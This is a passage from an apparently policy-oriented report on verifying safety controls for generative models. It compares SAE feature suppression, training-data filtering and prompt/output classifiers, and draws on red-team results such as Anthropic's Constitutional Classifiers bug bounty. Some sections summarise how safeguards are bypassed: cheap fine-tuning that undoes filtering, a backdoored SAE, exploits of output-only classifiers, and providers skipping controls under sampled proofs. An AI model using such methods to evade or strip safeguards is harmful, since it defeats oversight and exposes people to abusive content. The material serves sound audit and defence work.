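| SAE weights | Hash 71ab… | Execution, internal-state |
| Code and settings | Hash c05e…; block 18, all steps; writes 0 wherever a listed feature exceeds 0.3 | Execution, internal-state |
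| Feature list | 14 features with example patches, such as 8812, "bare chest" | Internal-state |
| Log before the edit | A listed feature exceeded 0.3 at 212 of 12,800 points; average reconstruction error 0.21 | Execution |
| Log after the edit | Highest value on a second reading: 0.28 | Internal-state |
| Test report for this version | Forbidden pictures from 5,000 test prompts: 2 with the control on, 61 with it off | Tested-output |
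| Red-team report for this version | No successes in 1,000 runs of one attack program that works through prompts | Adversarial, for that program only |

Only the two reports concern what the service produces, and they apply to this picture only if the hashes in them match those in the picture's record. The code is set to leave values of 0.3 or less unchanged, so the company can truthfully say of this picture that "no listed feature was above 0.3", but not that "the features were at zero".

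The reconstruction error is included because a count of edits can be ambiguous. For a picture of a mountain, the count would be zero whether the control found nothing to edit or never ran. The reconstruction error is almost never zero and differs from picture to picture, so an auditor can check it by rerunning the request.

A complete log would need about 0.36 MB per picture before compression, with 14 features recorded at 12,800 points and two bytes per value. A service that makes 10 million pictures a day would produce about 3.6 TB of logs daily. A company would more likely log a summary and keep the prompt, the upload and the starting noise, so that it could regenerate the details later. Keeping the uploads would mean storing users' photographs, which creates a privacy problem.

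### Whether the labels are right

A label describes when a feature is active, not what suppressing it does to the picture. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the quality of an SAE's labels predicts its usefulness for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They scored the labels by having a language model describe each feature from examples, then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. They scored steering with AxBench's test of adding concepts to a model's answers.

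The rank correlation between the SAEs' label scores and steering scores was 0.298. If you pick two of these SAEs at random, the one with the better labels also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in SAEs that use about 50 features at a time, and it disappeared in those that use 500 or more.

Wang and colleagues then chose features by how much amplifying them changed the model's next-token probabilities. This improved steering by about 52% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between steering performance and label quality fell to about zero. A provider that picks features for their effect may therefore get better control from a list that is no easier to read. The experiment compared whole SAEs rather than individual features, so it doesn't show that any particular label is wrong. It also added concepts rather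 than suppressing them. *Steering LLMs?* also reported more encouraging results.

A label can also be accurate but cover only part of a concept. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, designed a score for how completely a single feature captures a concept. They find the feature that best detects the concept and note its accuracy, $a_0$. Then they remove it and note the accuracy of the next best feature, $a_1$. If $g$ is the average gain in accuracy from combining the best feature with others, the score is

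$$a_0 \times \frac{2(a_0 - a_1) + (1 - g)}{2}$$

A feature scores 1 if it detects the concept every time, no other feature does better than guessing, and combining it with others adds nothing. Ordinary SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B averaged 0.27 across toxic language, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information. For toxic language, the best feature was right 69% of the time, and the next best did about as well. Suppressing only the best feature would therefore leave an indicator of toxicity that is about as good.

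Härle and colleagues also trained SAEs with labelled examples, which raised the average score to 0.52. Ordinary SAEs needed 41 features on average to match the accuracy of one feature trained this way. But the score for toxicity was only 0.37, probably because toxicity covers several narrower concepts, such as hate speech and profanity. "Sexualised" is also a broad concept, so the image company will probably need many features for it even after training with labelled examples.

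### Two SAEs, two lists

Any feature list is specific to one SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. When the SAEs had about 131,000 features and were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across initializations. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations but doesn't completely list the features the model uses.

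This makes it impractical for a regulator to publish a list of forbidden features, even for a single model, because the number 8812 identifies a feature only within the SAE it came from. A second SAE might have revealed a nudity feature that the company's SAE missed.

Later work makes the problem look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The others had little effect individually, and many responded to rare details of wording. Even these weren't pure noise, because different SAEs found the same small group of directions and divided it up differently.

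An auditor could ask the company to train a second SAE from a different initialization. If the listed features reappear, the list probably reflects something in the model. If they don't, the auditor can check whether the suppressed directions, taken together, cover the same part of the activation space as the matching features in the new SAE. A control that works only with one particular SAE deserves much less trust.

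### What an intervention log explains

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, built a control that keeps an unusually detailed log. A small network reads Gemma 2 2B's activations at each token and picks one SAE feature to amplify. It learns which features to pick by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers or for refusing harmful requests. An inspector can see from the log which feature the control amplified at each token.

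The labels in this log are poor guides to the results. A feature labelled "emotional relationships" helped the model solve problems about speed, while "mathematical notation" failed on some arithmetic. The HarmBench results also raise doubts about how much the choice of feature matters:

| How the control picks a feature | Score on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| No steering | 41.46% |
| Random feature | 45.35% |
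| Most active feature | 48.03% |
| Trained network | 49.12% |

Picking features at random produced half the improvement, and always picking the most active one produced more than four fifths of it. The unsteered score also had a standard deviation of about 9 points over three runs, more than the whole gain. A perfect log of what the control did can therefore provide very little information about why the model refused.

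The score rose to 87.14% when Cho and colleagues steered several layers at once. They kept the single-layer version as their main method because steering many layers makes it hard to attribute a result to any one feature. A provider could face the same choice between a control that works better and a log that people can follow.

The log is more useful as a guide to further experiments. In some maths problems, Cho and colleagues found runs with identical text up to a certain token, after which different feature choices led to right and wrong answers. This identifies the token where the choice mattered. The image company could similarly regenerate a picture from the same starting noise, lifting one suppression at a time, to see what each edit had changed.

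An auditor also has to treat the SAE itself as a possible risk. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tampered SAE can change a language model's behaviour while barely affecting several common quality measures.

### Trusted hardware

The company's software writes every entry in the specimen record, so a dishonest company could fill it with plausible numbers. Special hardware can supply some independent evidence. In a trusted execution environment, the processor and GPU keep the program in encrypted memory that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. The signature traces back to the manufacturer, so an outsider can check it.

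This adds little running time. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested a system of this kind with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that attestation, the signed measurement, added no slowdown to a machine already in confidential mode. Confidential mode itself takes extra time to copy data in and out of protected memory, but this delay matters less as requests and batches get larger.

The measurement covers what the machine loaded at launch. If the server fetches its feature list afterwards, or has a setting that turns suppression off for certain customers, a valid signature doesn't show which list or setting applied to a given picture. The measured code therefore has to check the list's hash and write the log entry itself. The auditor also has to trust the chip maker. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation depends on the vendor's keys and firmware and works only on certain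 chips.

### Replaying a request

An auditor who has the model, the SAE and the record can also rerun a request from the same starting noise and compare the pictures. The comparison can't require an exact match, because rounding differences between machines can change the result. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) handles this for language models by giving a trusted copy of the model the same random seed that the provider used. With the seed fixed, the output can vary so little that the tokens themselves are evidence of what the provider ran, with no extra overhead for the provider. Another version compares compact fingerprints of the activations. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead tests whether the provider's computation stayed within an acceptable distance of a full-precision model that the provider committed to in advance.

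Replay requires the weights, the full input and the seed, and, as Song points out, customers of a closed service have none of these. A regulator with legal powers could demand them, but would need to replay requests where the control should have changed the picture. If the control would have made no edit, the service produces the same picture with or without it, so a perfect match doesn't show whether the control ran. A control that adds a fixed vector every time is easier to check, because leaving it out alters every computation.

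### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can offer outsiders the same kind of check without giving them the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them, and then attaches a proof file to each reply. Anyone can use that file to verify that the committed model produced the reply from the given prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from several universities and the company StarkWare.

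FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that handles smaller models and doesn't hide their weights.

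| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Cost compared with ordinary inference | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | About 17 seconds | 19 seconds |

The overhead ratios come from different hardware and different baselines, so they don't show which system is faster. But progress has been quick. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a model with only 7 billion parameters. Solberg estimates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token.

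Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. A text service with 10 million such requests a day would pay $640,000 a day to prove them all, or $640 to prove a random one in a thousand. If the company had skipped the control in the one reply out of a thousand where it mattered, those 10,000 random checks would almost certainly find a case. This works only if the company has to commit to its records before it learns which requests the auditor will pick.

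These systems prove the computation of an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic isn't exactly repeatable. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The provider has to serve this integer version for the proof to apply to its replies. According to Solberg, FlashProve checks only one token of a reply by default and doesn't check random sampling. Pogorelec also notes Anthropic's warning that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code may not match exactly.

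For feature suppression, the commitment has to cover the SAE, the feature list and the set values as well as the model. A valid proof that the plain model produced an output would count against the company, because it would show that the output was computed without the control. Including these parts seems feasible, since an SAE uses the same kinds of operation as the model around it, but the published demonstrations are for plain language models rather than image generators with suppression.

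Schemes that save computation by checking only a sample of the work may miss the control. Song's system works with ordinary floating-point models and verifies randomly chosen blocks. At its default setting, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong on every response and still pass. This check can still catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model. But a control like SAeUron adds at most about 10% to running time, so a provider that left it out might stay well below the limit. A sampling scheme would have to check the suppression step every time to be useful here.

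### Copies that run without the control

All these methods help a provider prove its control was running. They don't constrain people who download the model, because the weights file doesn't include the SAE, the feature list or the suppression code.

Publishing the missing parts alongside the weights would let honest users prove to their own customers that the control was on. Sable suits open models best, because its proofs would gradually leak secret weights. A control that adds the same vector to every activation can be built into the model file, since adding a constant is the same as changing the layer's bias. An ordinary download would then include the control, but anyone who knew the vector could subtract it. An edit that depends on the current feature values can't be stored in a bias, so it needs the SAE's encoder at run time or a weight edit like PEAK's.

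### After a model update

When the company updates its image model, the hash in the record changes, but the SAE is still the one trained on the old model's activations. An old SAE sometimes works well enough on an updated model. Cho and colleagues reused existing SAEs on a fine-tuned version of Gemma without retraining them, and steering raised its exam score from 55.7% to 56.1%. This small gain on exam questions is weak evidence that a nudity feature would survive an update. Fine-tuning can also repurpose existing features, according to earlier research that Ahlers and colleagues cite.

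An outdated feature list can produce reassuring logs. Suppose the control edited 3% of pictures before a model update and 0.5% afterwards. Users may have started asking for fewer nudes, or the new model may represent nudity in directions that the old features barely detect. In the second case, every listed feature stays below its limit because the control is monitoring the wrong directions. A sudden drop in edits after an update should prompt an investigation.

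The company could instead train a new SAE, but then it has to build and label a new list, because the old feature numbers no longer apply. Either way, it should check that the listed features still respond to the content in their example patches, and then repeat its tests. To keep claiming a failure rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 clean test pictures per update. With weekly updates, people would have to judge more than 150,000 pictures a year.

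### Where the audit is easier and where it only looks easier

Feature-level records make failures easier to diagnose. Suppose a user reports a forbidden picture. If the log shows no edits, the suppression list probably lacks a feature or the threshold is too high. If it shows hundreds of edits, the content reached the picture by another route. Engineers can test either explanation by regenerating the picture from the same noise. When an output classifier misses a picture, its log usually contains only a score that was too low.

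Feature suppression may also be easier to include in a proof of inference than a separate classifier, because it is part of the model's own computation. Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version of FlashProve-Next, though a provider could cover one with a separate commitment.

A weight edit is much easier to verify, however. Once an auditor knows that the service runs a file with a certain hash, they don't have to check a list, a threshold or a log. Filtering the training data also needs no switch at run time, though an auditor has to check where the data came from.

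Readability is the feature list's least trustworthy advantage. An inspector can read 14 labels in a minute, but the labels only weakly predict what suppression will do, and the list doesn't show what it leaves out. A classifier's internals are harder to read, but it labels finished pictures, so a person can look at the same picture and disagree. An auditor with a set of labelled pictures can count a classifier's mistakes without running the image generator, but to count a feature list's mistakes, the auditor has to generate new pictures and have people or another classifier judge them.

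## Filtering the training data

A provider that filters its training data removes forbidden material before the model can learn from it. Filtering happens once, so it needs no log for each picture and no extra code that a user could leave out. Recital 12 of the EU's amending regulation lists data cleaning as an example of a safeguard. But a guarantee based on filtering requires knowing what the filter missed and what the model can still do without the material it caught.

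### How a filter works

To filter out illegal images, providers usually start with hash matching. They compute a hash of every file and compare it with lists of known abuse images kept by child-protection organisations. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while a perceptual hash also finds resized copies because it gives similar values for pictures that look alike. Neither method can detect abuse images that have not been listed.

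For everything else, a classifier scores each item and the provider removes those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more forbidden items but also removes more harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of its target documents, but only 44% of the documents it removed were targets. In a corpus with a million forbidden documents, such a filter would miss 20,000 of them and remove about 1.25 million harmless ones.

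People can't look at billions of files, so human review mostly means labelling samples, choosing the threshold and settling borderline cases.

SAE features can help label the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) wanted to remove individual medical words and phrases from training text while keeping the rest of each document. They took 600 medical features from an existing SAE and marked a token as medical when at least two of them were unusually active, then extended the marks to neighbouring tokens. Running the SAE over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used these labels to train a small classifier.

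### Counting what the filter missed

Suppose a corpus of a billion pictures contains a million forbidden ones, and the filter misses 1% of them. That leaves 10,000 forbidden pictures, or about one in every 100,000. A reviewer who checks 30,000 random pictures from the cleaned corpus has a 74% chance of finding none.

Testing the filter on forbidden pictures that people have already labelled is more efficient. If it catches all 300 in a sample, its miss rate is probably no more than 1%. This estimate holds only if the labelled pictures resemble the forbidden ones in the corpus, but pictures from a hash list may not resemble unlisted ones.

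*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) measured the miss rates of more than 20 methods on a related task, which was to find every picture that shows a child. The best method found 93.9% of the pictures of children in one dataset, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures without a child. In a second dataset, of 34.3 million pictures with faces, it found 87.3%, which would leave an estimated 518,776 pictures of children. That estimate is based on 237 hand-labelled pictures of children, and sampling error in the detection rate alone gives a range of about 370,000 to 720,000.

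### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

Developers trained Stable Diffusion using LAION-5B, an index of links to more than five billion captioned pictures on the web. LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled the index, had filtered it for illegal content before publishing it, but Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported child abuse images in the dataset. The search used hashes and image analysis to find 3,226 suspected items, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. The true number is probably higher because the researchers examined only part of the dataset (SiliconANGLE, *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset*, 2023).

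The nonprofit withdrew the dataset and eight months later announced a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). 404 Media reported that LAION had compared the links and images with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. Many of those links were probably dead already, so The Decoder describes the number as an upper limit on the links that might lead to abuse images. But the count covers only images on the lists, and it is lower than the number the Stanford researchers had suspected.

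Anyone with an old copy of the dataset can compare it with the new version and delete the entries that were removed, but this doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where Thiel worked, therefore wanted platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, according to Fortune (2023).

Outsiders could find these images because LAION had published its index. If a company had made the same mistake with private data, nobody outside the company would have known.

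### What an auditor can verify

If a provider freezes its dataset and records a hash of every file, an auditor can later confirm that nothing has changed. The auditor can repeat the hash matching without looking at any pictures, and label a random sample to estimate the error rate. A list of links is a weaker record because pictures disappear from the web. Creţu and colleagues could download only 34.3 million of the 50 million pictures originally in one collection.

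A frozen dataset doesn't prove that the company trained the model only on that data. The company might have added other data later, or started from a model that someone else had trained on unfiltered pictures. Trusted hardware could in principle sign a record of the training run that includes the dataset's hash, much as it can sign a record of the code that serves a request. Without something like that, an auditor has to rely on the company's statement about the data and whatever penalty the company faces for lying.

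Few commercial providers offer even that much detail. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) treats the LAION case as an extreme example of a wider problem, which is that developers lack or don't share clear records of their training material. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that the public doesn't know how developers currently filter their data or how well their methods work. The safety section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is fairly typical in listing categories that the developers filtered, such as sexual content and sensitive personal data, without giving an error rate for any of them. Stella Biderman, who worked on the best-known filtering experiment, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data because of competition and copyright risks.

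When the data are secret, an outsider can test what the model produces, but can't tell whether a good result comes from the filter.

### Assembling forbidden pictures from permitted parts

Even a filter that makes no mistakes can leave a model able to draw things that weren't in its training data. A model trained on separate pictures of zebras and sofas can usually draw a zebra on a sofa. To stop its model from combining nudity with faces, the image company would have to remove all faces or all nudity from the data. Removing faces would make for a poor product and wouldn't stop a user from uploading a face, so the company would have to remove all nudity, including medical pictures and art.

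Creţu and colleagues tested this strategy for child abuse material, which combines children with sexual content. Removing every picture of a child should prevent the combination, if the filter works. For ethical and legal reasons they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Using only prompts, they needed at most 12 attempts to get the stand-in from a filtered model with 95% probability, which implies a success rate of a little over 20% per attempt. The children looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models. As a side effect of the filtering, one model had trouble drawing playgrounds, presumably because most pictures of playgrounds have children in them.

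These models were small by commercial standards. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well at commercial scale, because a filter with the same miss rate leaves more unwanted pictures in a larger dataset and larger models combine concepts more easily.

A broader filter can work much better, but it can also produce a model that few customers would want. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier image model whose developers removed all pictures of people from the training data and then couldn't get it to draw a person.

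Stable Diffusion 2 is the best-known commercial attempt at partial filtering. Its developers left out of its training data pictures that a classifier had scored as very likely to be not safe for work, but later studies cited by Creţu and colleagues found that the model could still produce sexually explicit pictures. Many users disliked the filtered versions and kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they already had and which filtering a newer model's data could not change.

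To see what perfect filtering would achieve, Creţu and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a Pokémon character that didn't exist when the model was trained. No prompt produced it. After brief fine-tuning on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 generated pictures showed it wearing glasses, as requested. So perfect filtering, at least for this character, stopped people who could only write prompts but not someone who could retrain the model.

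The result also confirms the doubt about retraining tests for concept erasure, because this model quickly learned a character that it had certainly never contained.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

The most thorough test of whether filtering lasts was done on language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying how much dangerous biology they filtered out of the training data.

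Their filter started with a list of keywords that another language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these keywords stayed in the training data. In the two-stage version, a classifier then judged the rest, using less than 1% of the computing power that training took. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two keywords, about 8.4% of those in the main training phase.

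The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology. When they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than guessing. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from Anthropic. Filtering out weapons information cut accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, relative to guessing, and preserved the useful abilities they measured.

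O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted substantially for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid the added safeguards. This is an advantage over some forms of concept erasure, where fine-tuning on a few pictures of a dog restored the model's ability to generate nudity.

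When the prompt included a passage containing the dangerous answer, the filtered models could use it about as well as the unfiltered one. A safeguard added after training, which scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and dangerous information in the prompt.

An image service has the same weakness whenever a user uploads a photograph, because filtering the training data cannot remove what the photograph contains.

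O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise facts found in few documents than for general tendencies such as toxicity. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to attack than unfiltered ones. The biology result may not apply to nudity, which is neither a precise fact nor a tendency.

### Whether the protection lasts

Later work suggests that Casper made too strong a claim when announcing *Deep Ignorance*. He said that "the resulting model had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training (University of Oxford, 2025).

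In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated that an attacker with a suitable dataset could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. In their own experiment, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that analyse proteins. This reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, and left performance on other proteins mostly unchanged. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had three billion parameters.

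Getting the data may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues note that the hazardous-biology datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. That barrier hardly exists for nudity, because nude images are easy to find.

Rathi and Radford found that removing individual tokens from the training data worked much better than removing whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. With token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. An attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning data to undo token filtering as to undo RMU, the fine-tuning method for removing knowledge. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much data as undoing RMU, a far smaller advantage than *Deep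 Ignorance* found.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) supplemented document filtering by using some of the removed medical documents, at regular intervals during training, to train the model to predict medical text less well. They call this suppression, but it changes the weights and doesn't involve SAE features. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text an attacker needed to bring each model's predictions back to the level of an unfiltered model's.

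| Parameters | Document filter alone | Filter, then RMU | Filter with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER made the largest model about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone, but restoring it still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to train it. The document filter alone became slightly easier to undo as the models grew, whereas filtering became harder to undo in larger protein models. Nobody yet has a reliable rule for predicting how much training it would take to undo a filter in a much larger commercial model.

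In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that the absence of information from a model can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. Speed also depends on how the weights are arranged, so two models that give identical answers can learn at different rates. When they rearranged the weights of a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model without changing its answers, it learned the hazardous questions it was trained on about as well as the unfiltered model. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because their attacks were much shorter than those in the original study and the filtered model still trailed by six percentage points on new questions.

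### Filtering and feature suppression compared

For filtering, an execution claim means that the stated filter processed all the data that trained this model. If the claim is true, it covers every picture the model will ever make, and an auditor only has to check that the service runs the right model file. But the evidence is about a training run that may have ended a year ago. By contrast, the company can replay a request today to prove that a feature control ran, which takes much less computation than repeating the training.

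Filtering doesn't support a claim about a model's internal state, because it sets no feature to any value. Rathi and Radford found that a simple linear readout picked out medical tokens in models trained without medical text only slightly less well than in unfiltered models. The filtered models could recognise the subject without knowing much about it. An auditor who finds a nudity feature in a filtered image model therefore can't conclude that the filter failed.

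Outsiders can check a claim about tested outputs the same way for both methods, but it is much harder to tell whether filtering caused the result than whether feature suppression did. The company can switch suppression off and rerun the prompts, whereas testing a filter requires a second model trained on unfiltered data. Researchers have trained such pairs at modest sizes, but few companies would pay to train a commercial model twice.

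Against adversaries, filtering has its clearest advantage over feature suppression when a developer releases the weights. Someone who downloads the model can leave out the suppression code, but needs data and further training to restore what a filter removed. The developer can claim that the training data contained no file on a given list, and that claim stays true after release. However, the developer can't claim that nobody will teach the model the missing content, which for nudity probably takes little data or training. On a hosted service without fine-tuning, customers can't retrain the model, so the filter's main weaknesses are the prohibited pictures it missed, prohibited content the model can make by combining permitted parts, and whatever users upload.

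After a user reports a forbidden picture, the company can correct a feature control within hours. If it relied on filtering the training data instead, engineers would have to find and remove the relevant pictures and retrain the model. The old model would keep generating such pictures until the new one was ready.

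## Classifiers on prompts and outputs

Filtering the training data doesn't screen the photographs that users upload, so a service like OpenAI's also checks the generator's inputs and outputs. These checks leave the model's abilities intact and are meant to block forbidden content before the user sees it.

### Why rare violations make false alarms expensive

Like the filters for training data, these classifiers score each item and block it if the score is above a threshold the company sets. An input classifier scores the prompt and any uploaded picture before generation starts, and an output classifier scores the result. Here too, lowering the threshold catches more violations but causes more false alarms.

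Suppose a share $\pi$ of all requests is forbidden, the guard catches a share $r$ of those, and it wrongly blocks a share $f$ of the permitted ones. The share of blocks that are correct is then

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The next table applies this to an invented service with 10 million requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is forbidden.

| Threshold | Forbidden, caught | Forbidden, missed | Permitted, blocked | Blocks that are correct |
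|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ($r$ = 99%, $f$ = 3%) | 990 | 10 | 299,970 | 0.3% |
| Middle ($r$ = 95%, $f$ = 0.5%) | 950 | 50 | 49,995 | 1.9% |
| High ($r$ = 80%, $f$ = 0.05%) | 800 | 200 | about 5,000 | 13.8% |

At the middle setting, the guard lets 99.5% of permitted requests through, but 98 of every 100 requests it blocks are also permitted. On a nudifier site where half the requests are forbidden, 99.5% of the requests blocked at the same setting would be forbidden. A regulator given an accuracy figure therefore needs to know how common violations were in the traffic it was measured on.

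An image can be checked before it is shown, but people expect a chat reply to appear word by word. A streaming classifier updates its score at every token and cuts the reply off once the score passes a threshold, though it can't retract words already shown. Checking every token also gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. If each token of a harmless reply had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering one, the classifier would cut off almost 5% of harmless 500-token replies. Real scores change gradually from token to token, so the actual share would be smaller, but designers still have to deal with the problem.

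### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's guard against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has probably had more published attack testing than any other. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. The researchers start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted subjects (such as school chemistry) and forbidden ones (such as acquiring restricted chemicals). A language model without refusal training writes sample requests and replies for each category, and the researchers add translated, reworded and disguised copies. They then fine-tune two language models on the samples, one to score prompts and one to score replies as they stream. An inspector can read the constitution as easily as a list of features, but, like that list, it doesn't show what the trained system actually does.

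For the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty, and about 183 actively participated. They knew the system's design and could earn up to $15,000 for a prompting strategy that got detailed answers to ten weapons questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One report appeared to only because a server fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

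This is impressive, but the prototype that survived the test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial service. The test also favoured the defender by counting only attacks that worked on every question, which made sense because someone building a weapon needs many correct answers. Four reports contained a successful attack on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, although Sharma and colleagues think that many attackers satisfied the automatic grader without learning much of use. The image company can't adopt the test's standard, because a single sexualised picture of a classmate does the harm by itself.

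The researchers also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts with different parts of the defence in place, which is the comparison an auditor would want. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one trained to refuse. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate is low because many attackers had watered down their questions to get past the defence. Even so, the classifiers accounted for most of the reduction.

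A later version, with rules only for chemical weapons, was practical to run. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. Refusals on live traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. With the broader rules on all four kinds of weapon, the same method had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%. A company with a long content policy will probably see more requests blocked.

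### Judging the prompt and the reply together

Some replies look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit this because the first version's output classifier scored replies without the prompt. They replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the prompt. The image company's equivalent would be a check that receives the uploaded photograph, the instruction and the finished picture. It could look for clothes that had been removed from the photograph, whereas a check on the finished picture alone can only look for nudity.

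Exchange classifiers take more computing power to run, so the researchers then built a cascade, in which a first stage that needs little computing power screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't block anyone. In the last version, the first stage is a probe on the protected model's activations.

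| Design | High-risk attacks found | Added computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A high-risk attack here is one that got more than five of eight weapons questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The one successful attack on the newest design took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of effort, and it did not work on all eight questions.

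The newest design clearly needs less compute than the oldest one in the table. If the oldest added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as Sharma and colleagues measured for their design, the newest adds less than 1%. It is less certain that the newest design is more robust. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, but would still have turned up one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in the models being guarded, the questions and the rewards.

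Cunningham and colleagues report that their newest design refuses 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, measured on a month of real traffic. In their own table, the older design refuses 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs refuse slightly less than the newest. The improvement looks nearly eightfold in their comparison because they use the 0.38% from 2025 as the baseline. Still, the rate is low, and this time the red team attacked a system at a setting that a company could use.

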